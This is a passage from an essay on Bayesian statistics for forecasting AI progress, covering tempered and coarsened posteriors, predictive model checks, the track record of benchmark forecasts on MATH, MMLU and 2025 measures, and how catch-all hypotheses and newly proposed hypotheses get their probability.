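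Choosing the power is difficult. SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method, tries a range of powers on the data in sequence. At each step it draws a candidate at random from the tempered posterior and scores that candidate's prediction of the next observation. It then selects the power with the lowest average loss. Scoring single candidates prevents a mixture of bad ones from looking good. In the polynomial example it chose a power of about 0.4, and predictions became very good. Putting a prior on the power and updating it in the usual way didn't work. Jewson lists several other methods, including some that choose the power so that credible intervals contain the target as often as they should. All of these methods need a fair amount of data, and the toy forecaster has only one measurement, so its power of 0.3 is a guess.

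Tempering has some theoretical support as a substitute for a better model. Medina and colleagues found that tempering a misspecified model's posterior brings it closer to the posterior of a more flexible, correct model. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* cites this result and applies tempering to cancer genetics.

### Coarsened posteriors

A fixed power only delays false confidence. If there are three more doublings each year, a power of 0.3 means the 7-month candidate passes 99% after four years instead of one. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) proposed a version that stops confidence from growing this way. Their coarsened posterior allows for small discrepancies between the model and reality by using the probability that a candidate would produce data close to those observed, whereas ordinary updating uses the probability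 of the exact data.

If the forecaster measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and gives the tolerance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with power

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of observations. The power falls as data accumulate, so that *n* observations never count for more than α of them. Roughly speaking, α is the largest sample that could plausibly have come from a candidate the forecaster is still willing to tolerate.

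Miller and Dunson illustrate this with an experiment that should give heads half the time but, because of some small corruption, gives heads 51% of the time. They compare two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that the chance of heads could be anything, and set α at 1,250 to tolerate errors of about two percentage points. For 100,000 tosses with 51% heads, their formulas give the fair coin an ordinary posterior of about one in two million, but a coarsened posterior of 96%. With 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior falls to about 0.4%.

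The next table applies both methods to the toy forecast, assuming each year again brings three measured doublings. Setting α to 3/7 makes the coarsened power 0.3 in the first year. Miller and Dunson had much larger samples in mind, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Years of three doublings | 7-month candidate, ordinary updating | Fixed power of 0.3 | Coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 80% | 80% |
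| 2 | 99.99% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | over 99.9999% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The coarsened posterior leaves some uncertainty about which candidate is better, no matter how long the run. Miller and Dunson say its main disadvantage is that it is sometimes less concentrated than one would like, for instance when the model is more accurate than expected.

After the toy forecaster's first year, ordinary updating gives an average growth rate of 1.71 doublings a year, and tempering gives 1.57. Tempering moves the forecast further from the three doublings just observed because it returns weight to the slower candidate. Both methods work best when one of the candidates is nearly right and the data contain some distortion, but they don't help much when the right growth rate is not among the candidates.

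### Weighting candidates by their joint predictions

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) try to preserve uncertainty in a different way. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, they argue that tempered posteriors share the basic fault of ordinary ones, because they still converge on a single best-fitting candidate. They point to the Hubble tension in cosmology, where measurements contradict the standard model's prediction of how fast the universe is expanding. More of the same measurements wouldn't make cosmologists more certain of any version of the model.

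Ordinary updating in effect scores each candidate's predictions separately and then averages the scores, whereas the predictively oriented posterior scores the predictions of the whole weighted mixture. If one candidate is true, it still ends up with all the weight, but if different candidates explain different parts of the data, the weights settle at a mixture. However, there's no simple rule for revising the weights when a new observation arrives, and the calculation is difficult. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie and Sharrock, 2026) derives an approximation that makes standard simulation methods usable and tries it on problems in physics and epidemiology.

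In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the mixture assigned high probabilities to the data, but its average curve was badly wrong. A mixture like that could mislead a forecaster who extrapolates a trend to AGI, because the extrapolation depends on the curve.

In the toy forecast, the new method would fix the case where the true doubling time is 8.8 months. As measurements accumulated, the weights would settle at half on each candidate instead of drifting toward one of them. But if the horizon doubles three times a year, both candidates are too slow, and any weight on the 12-month one makes the mixture's predictions worse. The method would therefore eventually put all the weight on the 7-month candidate, just as ordinary updating does. To predict three doublings a year, the forecaster has to add a faster candidate.

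## Checking a model against its own predictions

The toy forecaster's posterior gives the 7-month candidate 99%, but it doesn't show that a faster candidate is missing. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gave a more extreme example. A scientist compares three models and gets a posterior probability of 99.8% for the third. If a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times as probable as the other three together, adding it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.1%.

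Box concluded that scientists need two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. Estimation means working out what the data imply if the model is right, and Bayes' rule does that completely. Criticism means judging whether the data could plausibly have come from the model. He did this by comparing the data with the model's own predictions, a method he had set out in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). The method uses the denominator of Bayes' rule, which cancels out when a forecaster only compares candidates.

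### The prior predictive check

Box's check uses predictions that the forecaster could have written down before seeing any data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic *T*, a number that summarizes the data. In the toy forecast, this is the number of doublings in the year.
2. Draw a candidate at random according to the prior probabilities, then simulate a measurement from it, including measurement error.
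3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of simulated results at least as extreme as the real one.

For a model with parameters θ, the simulated data follow the prior predictive distribution:

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The toy model has only two candidates, so its predictive distribution is the average of two normal curves. About 255 of 100,000 simulated years would show three or more doublings, a tail probability of 0.255%, or about one in 390. All but two of those 255 years would come from the 7-month candidate.

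Box's own version counts every outcome at least as improbable as the real one, whether progress is faster or slower than expected. In the toy forecast, this adds slow years at least as improbable as the real one, in which the horizon would seem to shrink, and doubles the figure to 0.51%. A forecaster who would have been just as surprised by a very slow year should use the larger figure.

In Box's worked example, an experimenter expects a success rate of about 20%, with a prior about as firm as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten trials. Three successes give a tail probability of 42%, which is no reason to doubt the model, but eight give 0.13%, which is. Bayes' rule would still combine the prior and the eight successes into a posterior centered on 40%, a rate that neither supports. If the prior allows only one success rate, the check becomes an ordinary significance test.

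A bad result counts against the whole combination of candidates, prior weights and measurement error. If the toy forecaster replaces the normal error with the heavier-tailed *t* distribution from the last section, the tail probability rises from 0.255% to 2.8%. So the forecaster may have misjudged the measurement error rather than the growth rate.

### Why a low probability proves nothing by itself

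Any outcome is improbable if the forecaster describes it in enough detail. Each sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, yet one of them must happen. Suppose the toy forecaster records growth to the nearest thousandth of a doubling. Even the most likely value under the 7-month candidate then has a probability of 0.08%. That is lower than the 0.255% for three or more doublings, but nobody should be surprised to observe the most likely value.

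Adding up the whole tail solves this problem, because it compares the result with everything else that could have happened. But the answer depends on which statistic is used. Almost any dataset has some odd feature, so someone who looks through the data first can pick a statistic that makes the data seem extraordinary.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, advise checking a model with statistics that reflect its purpose. They describe models that fitted a sample's total badly and gave poor estimates of the population total, but could estimate the population median very well. For a timeline model, the relevant features are those that determine the date of AGI, such as whether growth is accelerating. The exact scatter of measurements around the trend may hardly matter.

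### The posterior predictive check

Gelman and his co-authors prefer to simulate from the model after fitting it. They trace the idea to work by Guttman in 1967 and credit its formal Bayesian definition to Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. The steps are the same as in Box's check, except that the forecaster draws candidates according to their posterior probabilities:

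$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

Here *y* is the real data and *y*ʳᵉᵖ is the data that might appear if someone repeated the measurement. In the toy forecast, nearly all the draws now come from the 7-month candidate, and the tail probability is 0.50%. That is double what it was before updating, but the model still fails the check.

The two checks can give opposite results. Gelman and his co-authors consider 100 measurements with an average of 5.1 and a largest value of 8.1. The model is a normal curve, with a prior that allows its center to lie anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. After fitting, 15% of simulated datasets have a larger maximum than the real one, so the model passes the posterior check. Under the prior, a typical simulated maximum is in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 is implausibly small and the model fails the prior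 check. They argue that a posterior check treats the prior as an "outmoded first guess", which is reasonable when the data have overwhelmed it.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected to this approach in an exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. In their example, a measurement of 500 was far out of line with the prior but passed the posterior check. Greenland said he would suspect a recording error or a serious misunderstanding of the subject, and wouldn't want to combine such data with the prior. Gelman answered that the fitted model was still fine for future predictions. For a timeline model, Greenland's advice to report both the prior and posterior checks seems better, because a few years of AI data rarely overwhelm the prior and forecasters usually intend the prior to express what they believe.

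### Using the same data twice

A posterior check compares the data with a model that has already been fitted to them. In the previous section, a forecaster assumed a constant but unknown growth rate and measured 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings in successive years. If the check uses the average, the observed value is 2.5. The fitted model also centers on 2.5, so half of the simulated averages exceed it. The same would be true whatever the measurements were, so the model can never fail this check.

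Another statistic is the last year's growth minus the first year's, which is 3. If the rate were constant, these two measurements would differ only because of error, and the chance of a difference of 3 or more would be about one in 90,000. This statistic works because fitting a constant rate can't change the difference between two years' measured growth.

Posterior predictive checks tend to miss misspecification, which *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) attributes to using the same data to fit the model and to check it. Even when a model is true, the checks' tail probabilities cluster around one half, whereas those of an ideal test would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A result of 10% may therefore be stronger evidence against the model than it would be in an ideal test. But a low result can also exaggerate the evidence, because, as *Posterior predictive p-values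 and the convex order* (2014) points out, results below a given threshold can occur up to twice as often under a true model as the threshold implies.

*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, 2005) proposes a correction that uses two rounds of simulation. The analyst simulates many datasets from the model, runs the posterior check on each one, and compares the tail probability from the real data with the simulated ones. Gelman thinks this is unnecessary. He reads the uncorrected probability directly as the chance that repeated data would be more extreme, and he isn't trying to reject true models at a fixed rate.

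The correction doesn't make an insensitive statistic sensitive. In the example of the average, every simulated dataset also gives 50%, so there is nothing to correct. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) describes an alternative, the holdout check, which fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. But each part is smaller than the full dataset, so the check may miss real faults.

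In the four-year example, the forecaster could fit the constant rate to the first two years and predict the average of the last two. The prediction would be 1.5 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the observed average is 3.5. If the model were right, an average that high would have about a one in 30,000 chance. Here even the average reveals the problem, because the model wasn't fitted to the years used to test it. A forecast published before the outcome has the same advantage.

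### Many checks at once

A forecaster who runs enough checks will eventually find a failure. If a sound model faces 20 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

With 20 independent checks, keeping the overall chance of rejecting a sound model near 1% would require a threshold of 0.05% for each check, and the toy forecast's 0.255% would pass. Someone who ran all 20 checks on a sound model and reported only the worst result would find one at least as extreme as 0.255% about 5% of the time.

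Gelman, Meng and Stern see no need to adjust for the number of checks, because they are only looking at a model's fit from various perspectives. That is reasonable for finding the model's weak points, but a forecaster who plans to discard the model after any failure needs to count the checks, including those other people ran. AI researchers follow dozens of benchmarks, and the results that make news are usually the ones that surprised people.

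In practice, checks of a model's predictions are rarely independent, which makes a string of failures harder to interpret. Predictions for ten benchmarks can fail together if they all depend on the same improvement in language models, and those ten failures may provide little more evidence than one.

### Whether a model can fail without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi value predictive checks because researchers can use them to reject a model "without recourse to a specific alternative". They assume every model is false, so they use the checks to learn how a particular one fails. Passing a check is informative only if the check is what they call severe, meaning that the model would probably have failed it if the suspected error were present.

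Gelman, Meng and Stern compare the forecaster to a shopper, who can refuse a defective product even if it's the only one in the shop. They also give a real example from brain scanning, where they checked a model against counts from 22,464 groups of detector readings. If the model had been right, a standard measure of misfit would almost certainly have been below about 23,000, but it was about 30,000. They could reject the model at once and then investigate possible causes, such as errors in the detector corrections or more random variation than the model allowed.

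Kruschke accepts that checks are useful for noticing problems but argues against relying on the tail probability. He generated 50 data points from a curved line with a few outliers, then fitted a straight line with normal errors. A statistic designed to detect the curvature gave a tail probability of 11.6%, which most analysts wouldn't treat as a failure. But when he added a curvature term to the model, its estimated coefficient was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is clear evidence of curvature.

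Kruschke then looked for a fault in the improved model, which had actually generated the data. He noticed a vague twist in the outliers, invented a statistic to measure it, and got a tail probability of 3.2%. By the usual 5% standard, he would have rejected the true model. He therefore recommends turning any suspicion into an explicit addition to the model and estimating it. Unlike an arbitrary statistic, an arbitrary addition has to overcome a skeptical prior.

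Abram Demski argues more generally in *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that judging a hypothesis on its own is like judging a plan on its own, where a 30% chance of success means little until you know what the other plans offer. He also cites Richards Heuer, whose book on intelligence analysis the CIA used for training. Heuer found that analysts who had to state their assumptions tended to insist they had none, but began to notice them when they compared their conclusion with alternatives. One commenter on Demski's essay added that the negation of a hypothesis isn't a hypothesis, because it makes no predictions.

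In the toy forecast, Gelman and Shalizi's approach gives a tail probability of 0.255%, which is reason enough to distrust the model's dates immediately. The direction of the miss suggests that growth is faster than either candidate allows. But the check can't distinguish a wrong growth rate from a wrong assumption about measurement error.

Comparing the model with explicit rivals can show which explanation the observation favors. A model with a 4-month doubling time, which predicts exactly three doublings, made the observation 27 times as probable as the original model with a 7-month doubling time did. A 7-month model with twice the measurement error made it 6 times as probable as the original did. The evidence therefore favors faster growth over noisier measurement, but only by a factor of 4.6.

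Comparing the model with rivals also shows how much a surprise should change the forecaster's beliefs. The 4-month candidate has a Bayes factor of 54 against the original model as a whole, and no rival with the same measurement error could have a higher one. If the forecaster had given the 4-month candidate a prior probability of 10%, its posterior would be 86%. With a prior of 1%, it would be only 35%. So even after a one-in-390 surprise, the original model can remain more probable than its best rival if the forecaster considered that rival implausible beforehand.

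So a failed check is reason enough for the forecaster to stop trusting the old dates, as Gelman and Shalizi say. Kruschke and Demski are right that calculating new dates requires a rival model, but their method works only for rivals that somebody can state. Another commenter on Demski's essay observed that the most important hypotheses are sometimes the ones nobody can state yet.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

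In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central estimates and their intervals. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results.

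| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3%, far in the upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68%, far in the upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to cause errors) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' credible intervals. The other two results fell toward the edges of the distributions, where the forecasters had still put a reasonable amount of probability.

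Counting the misses understates how surprising the results were. If four independent forecasts have accurate 90% intervals, there is a 5% chance that two or more results fall outside them. If the MATH and MMLU misses shared a cause and count as one, the chance of at least one miss among three is 27%. The direction of the errors also adds little evidence, since three or more of four results would land above their medians 31% of the time by chance. The case against the forecasts depends mainly on the size of the misses, especially the one for MATH.

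Part of the problem was that Hypermind limited how wide a distribution its forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later worked on the AI Futures Project's models, thought there was a 40% chance that, with a wider range allowed, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast. Samotsvety used a tool that allowed any distribution, yet the 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. The interface therefore can't explain the whole miss.

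The size of the forecasting error also depended on the exact date. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model whose developers released it on the day the forecasts resolved. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt describes Minerva as raising the MATH record from 7% to 50%. If the release had come a day later, the forecasts would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

The choice of statistic therefore matters. The score on a fixed day is much more sensitive to the timing of a single release than the date on which AI first passes 50%. The forecasters were still badly wrong about that date. Their median forecast for June 2025 was just over 50%, and AI reached that score three years early. Later scores confirm that they had underestimated the trend. The best score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting platform Metaculus,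 *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

### The second year and the Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt had found even the 2021 forecasts surprisingly optimistic, and after the first results he began to record his own. For June 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he passed both checks. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right but missed MMLU by a wide margin for the second year in a row.

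He also checked his reasoning. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought that together they could easily add 14 percentage points. The record rose by 18 points, to 69.6%, and most of the sources he had listed contributed, but he had overlooked that developers would train larger models on more data. Checking each source of improvement tests a model's structure more directly than checking its final number, because a forecaster can predict the total correctly while being wrong about what produced it.

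The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, collected forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, generalists with strong track records. Both groups forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 in two rounds. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, and the record score passed that in 2023. Steinhardt attributes this to the superforecasters not predicting Minerva, which appeared at about the time the first forecasts were due. The experts may have heard about Minerva before submitting theirs.

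After the second round, the experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The 94.8% on Barnett's question is just below that upper limit. Steinhardt's median was nearly the same as theirs, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. He thought experts new to forecasting had made their intervals too narrow, a mistake that a better growth curve would not have fixed.

In 2023 Steinhardt did not yet know the 2024 results, so he used Metaculus's forecast from that August as a stand-in. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. If forecasts are good, these chances should average 5%. This check gives an early warning, but it is only as reliable as the newer forecast, and all four figures could reflect the same news about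 language models.

Outside these two benchmarks, however, a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did (cited in Open Philanthropy's 2023 review of Metaculus's accuracy on AI). MATH and MMLU became famous partly because their results were surprising, so forecasts about them aren't a fair sample of AI forecasts.

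Forecasters did not necessarily apply what they learned from one question to related ones. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post was surprised that Metaculus's forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved. Forecasting errors on MATH and the Olympiad are likely to be in the same direction because the questions are closely related, so a large miss on MATH should have made forecasters reconsider their Olympiad forecasts.

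### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 survey participants, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, to predict the year's developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a broader test by comparing their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
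| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

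Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If each outcome were equally likely to land above or below the median, five or more would land above it 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a one-sided error. Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. The five benchmarks therefore provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

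Among the AI measures, the revenue forecast had the largest error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains some of the error, but the assumed growth rate was also too low. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

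Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Those medians imply a 12% chance of that if the three outcomes were independent, and a higher chance if the ratings tend to rise together, so the result is little cause for alarm.

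For 2026, the evidence comes from a single forecaster. Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts in mid-January. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by early March her forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative. She later decided that AI had also disproved her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found that case more ambiguous when she looked more closely.

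Cotra scored her forecasts five months early, which makes underestimates easier to find. A record score or time horizon can only rise, so it can pass a forecast in March, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Box made a related point about two experimenters, one who stops after a fixed number of trials and one who stops after a fixed number of successes. They may have identical data and identical posteriors, but their predictive checks differ because the results they could have obtained differ. Judging whether AI forecasters lean toward caution requires scoring every forecast at the end of the year, including those nobody had reason to revisit in March.

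Even a complete scorecard would provide little evidence about AGI dates unless the rival timeline models predicted different benchmark results. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away if they think the scores are a poor guide to what remains to be done. In Gelman and Shalizi's terms, a benchmark forecast is not a severe test of that belief. A severe test would have to measure something the two views predict differently, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

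## The catch-all hypothesis

The toy forecaster gave each of two candidates a prior of one half. Those probabilities add up to 1, so a 4-month candidate proposed after the surprising year has to start at zero, and updating can't raise a probability of zero. The forecaster could start again with three candidates and new priors, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to do so.

A catch-all hypothesis fixes this by reserving some probability for the possibility that none of the listed candidates is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, define it as every way of assigning probabilities to the evidence other than those in the stated hypotheses. For a timeline model, that includes growth curves nobody has proposed, as well as the wars and AI research bans that worried Halpern. A new hypothesis can take its prior from the catch-all's probability.

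### Savage's "something else"

In a discussion published in 1962, George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. The statistician Leonard Savage answered that one can always add "something else" to the end of the list, and that its probability is usually very small. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* reproduces the exchange.

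A question can easily obscure some of the alternatives, as Savage's own example shows. Asking for the melting point of californium seems to allow for every possible answer, but californium might turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually like glass. Asking for the time horizon's doubling time likewise assumes that it has one.

Dennis Lindley thought Barnard's point was a distraction. He held that a posterior only describes the hypotheses suggested so far, and if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that the new idea's prior would then be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero, because he kept a probability of ε for other hypotheses and his stated posterior was conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that the actual posterior now depended on ε. He added that "choice of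 letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny, but this ε could be anything up to 1.

Lindley's defense works for comparisons, because the surprising year favors the 7-month candidate over the 12-month one by 109 to 1 whatever ε is. But Barnard wanted to know what odds to offer on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", and those odds depend on ε. He also argued that two conditional probabilities may not be comparable if they come from different lists. For example, if two timeline models each give a 30% probability of AGI by 2030, each conditional on the truth being on that model's own list, a forecaster has no reason to treat the two figures alike. Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

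In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of a general account of scientific inference, in which scientists compare only the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed and add new ones as they appear. He disagreed with Savage about the catch-all's prior probability. Salmon (1990) explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Shimony thought experience had shown science to be difficult and frustrating, so stated hypotheses should get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. But he also advised against giving the catch-all a definite number.

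### The missing likelihood

Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood for the catch-all. Barnard asked Savage for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and said that nobody knows. Suppose the toy forecaster had put 10% on the catch-all and 45% on each candidate. The result of the surprising year then depends almost entirely on what the catch-all supposedly predicted:

| Assumed prediction of the catch-all | Probability density at three doublings | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of the 7-month candidate |
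|---|---|---|---|
| As poor a fit as the 7-month candidate | 0.03 | 18% | 81% |
| Anything from 0 to 6 doublings, all equally probable | 0.17 | 56% | 44% |
| Exactly three doublings, plus the usual measurement error | 0.80 | 86% | 14% |

The statement "neither candidate is true" gives no reason to prefer one of these rows over the others, so a forecaster who picks one has replaced the catch-all with a specific hypothesis.

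The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives the example of a pregnancy test. If the stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the test's false-positive rate is the likelihood of a positive result. This works because "not pregnant" is a familiar condition with plenty of data, whereas there is no such data for a catch-all made up of theories nobody has thought of.

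Romanovskiy considers and rejects giving the catch-all the average likelihood of the stated hypotheses. He objects that a new theory may give the evidence a very different probability from the old ones, as special relativity did for the constant speed of light. The toy forecast also shows that if the average uses the candidates' prior weights, the catch-all's posterior always equals its prior, here 10%. No surprise, however large, could then raise the probability that the list is incomplete.

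### When a small reserve matters

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that the missing likelihood of "something else" can matter a great deal, even if "something else" is as improbable as Savage supposed.

In their main example, an urn contains 10¹⁵ balls, and coin tosses have determined which of 26 theories describes its contents. Under theory A, which has a prior of about one half, every ball is labeled A except for a single Z. Theories B to Y follow the same pattern, each with about half the prior of the one before. Under theory Z, every ball is labeled Z, but its prior is only about one in 67 million. Someone then draws a Z ball. A Bayesian who had dropped theory Z as negligible would still give theory A a probability of about one half, because all the remaining theories made the draw equally improbable. With theory Z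 included, the probability of theory A falls to less than one in a million, and theory Z becomes almost certain.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that it is safe to ignore very improbable theories only if some theory already under consideration made the evidence reasonably probable, or if none of the ignored theories did. They suspect that neither condition held in many episodes in the history of science. When the ignored theories include ones nobody has thought of, a forecaster can hardly be sure of the second condition and has to rely on the first.

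The first condition matters a lot in the toy forecast. If the forecaster had measured 1.5 doublings, close to what both candidates predicted, a catch-all with a 10% prior could have risen to at most 13%, even if it had predicted 1.5 exactly. After a measurement of three doublings, it can reach 86%. A forecaster can therefore leave out the catch-all in an ordinary year, but not after a measurement that every candidate made improbable. The forecaster can use a predictive check to find out whether the measurement was that improbable.

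### Writing down a new hypothesis

The new hypothesis takes part of the catch-all's probability, and the old hypotheses keep theirs. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". The toy forecaster might give half of the 10% reserve to a 4-month candidate, leaving 5% for hypotheses that are still missing.

Earman objected that this procedure gives each new theory a smaller share than the last, until a new theory has little chance of success. If each one takes half of what remains of a 10% reserve, the fifth gets 0.3%. He also thought shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions, in which a new theory takes support from the old ones, as special relativity did from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham.

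Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the first problem by never giving the catch-all a number. In ordinary periods, their open-minded Bayesian states only probabilities that are conditional on the current list. When a new hypothesis arrives, the forecaster gives it a prior relative to the others, works out its posterior from all the evidence so far, and shrinks the old posteriors to make room:

$$P(H_i \mid E, \text{new list}) = (1-p)\,P(H_i \mid E, \text{old list})$$

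Here *p* is the posterior of the new hypothesis among the listed ones. All the old posteriors shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Adding the 4-month candidate to the toy forecast, with priors in the proportion 45 to 45 to 5, gives these results:

| Candidate | Posterior with two candidates | Posterior with three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month | 0.9% | 0.2% |
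| 7-month | 99.1% | 24.8% |
| 4-month | not listed | 75.0% |

The 7-month candidate is still 109 times as probable as the 12-month one, but it has lost three quarters of its probability without any new measurement. Earman's second complaint was about this kind of loss, which ordinary updating can't produce.

Preserving the ratios is a sensible default, but Romanovskiy argues that it has exceptions. The idea behind a new hypothesis can change how plausible the old ones look. If the forecaster thought of the 4-month candidate after realizing that AI was speeding up AI research, that realization might also be a reason to prefer 7 months to 12.

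Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method yields only conditional beliefs. The 75% is the probability of a 4-month doubling time if one of the three candidates is true. Barnard objected to Lindley's posteriors because they were conditional in the same way. Someone deciding how fast to prepare for AGI needs an unconditional probability, and to get one they would have to assign a probability to the catch-all after all. The method also leaves it to the forecaster to decide when to look for a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that people typically do so when the evidence was very improbable under every hypothesis on the list.

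### Whether a surprise can support the hypothesis it prompted

The 4-month candidate gets its 75% from the same three doublings that made the forecaster think of it. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' rule seems to rule this out. Once a forecaster has updated on evidence, the probability of that evidence is 1, and updating on it again changes nothing. On this reasoning, old evidence could never support a new theory, although scientists often treat it as if it did.

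Wenmackers and Romeijn defend the scientists with a story about a food inspector. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five dishes she tests are positive. With equal priors, the dirty kitchen is over three million times as probable as the clean one, but even a dirty kitchen had only about a 0.03% chance of producing five positives. She then realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as the dirty kitchen. It would be strange to require her to test five more dishes before she could suspect the strips.

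One proposal is to give the new hypothesis the prior it would have had before the evidence came in, and then apply Bayes' rule as usual. Critics say this risks counting the evidence twice, because someone who has already seen the data may choose both the hypothesis and its prior to fit it.

The inspector's case is relatively safe, because contaminated strips are an ordinary possibility that she could have described in advance, with no number to adjust. The toy forecaster's case is more doubtful, because if there had been two and a half doublings, the forecaster would have proposed a doubling time of 4.8 months instead, and that candidate would have fitted just as well.

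It is fairer to give the 5% prior to the broader hypothesis that the horizon doubles at some other steady rate, with every rate from 0 to 6 doublings a year equally probable. Three doublings were 5.7 times as probable under this hypothesis as under the 7-month candidate, and 27 times as probable under the 4-month candidate, which the forecaster tailored to the result. The broader hypothesis has a posterior of 39%, compared with 75% for the 4-month candidate. The surprise still supports faster growth, but about half of the apparent confidence came from choosing the 4-month figure after seeing the result.

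### The loss of guaranteed convergence

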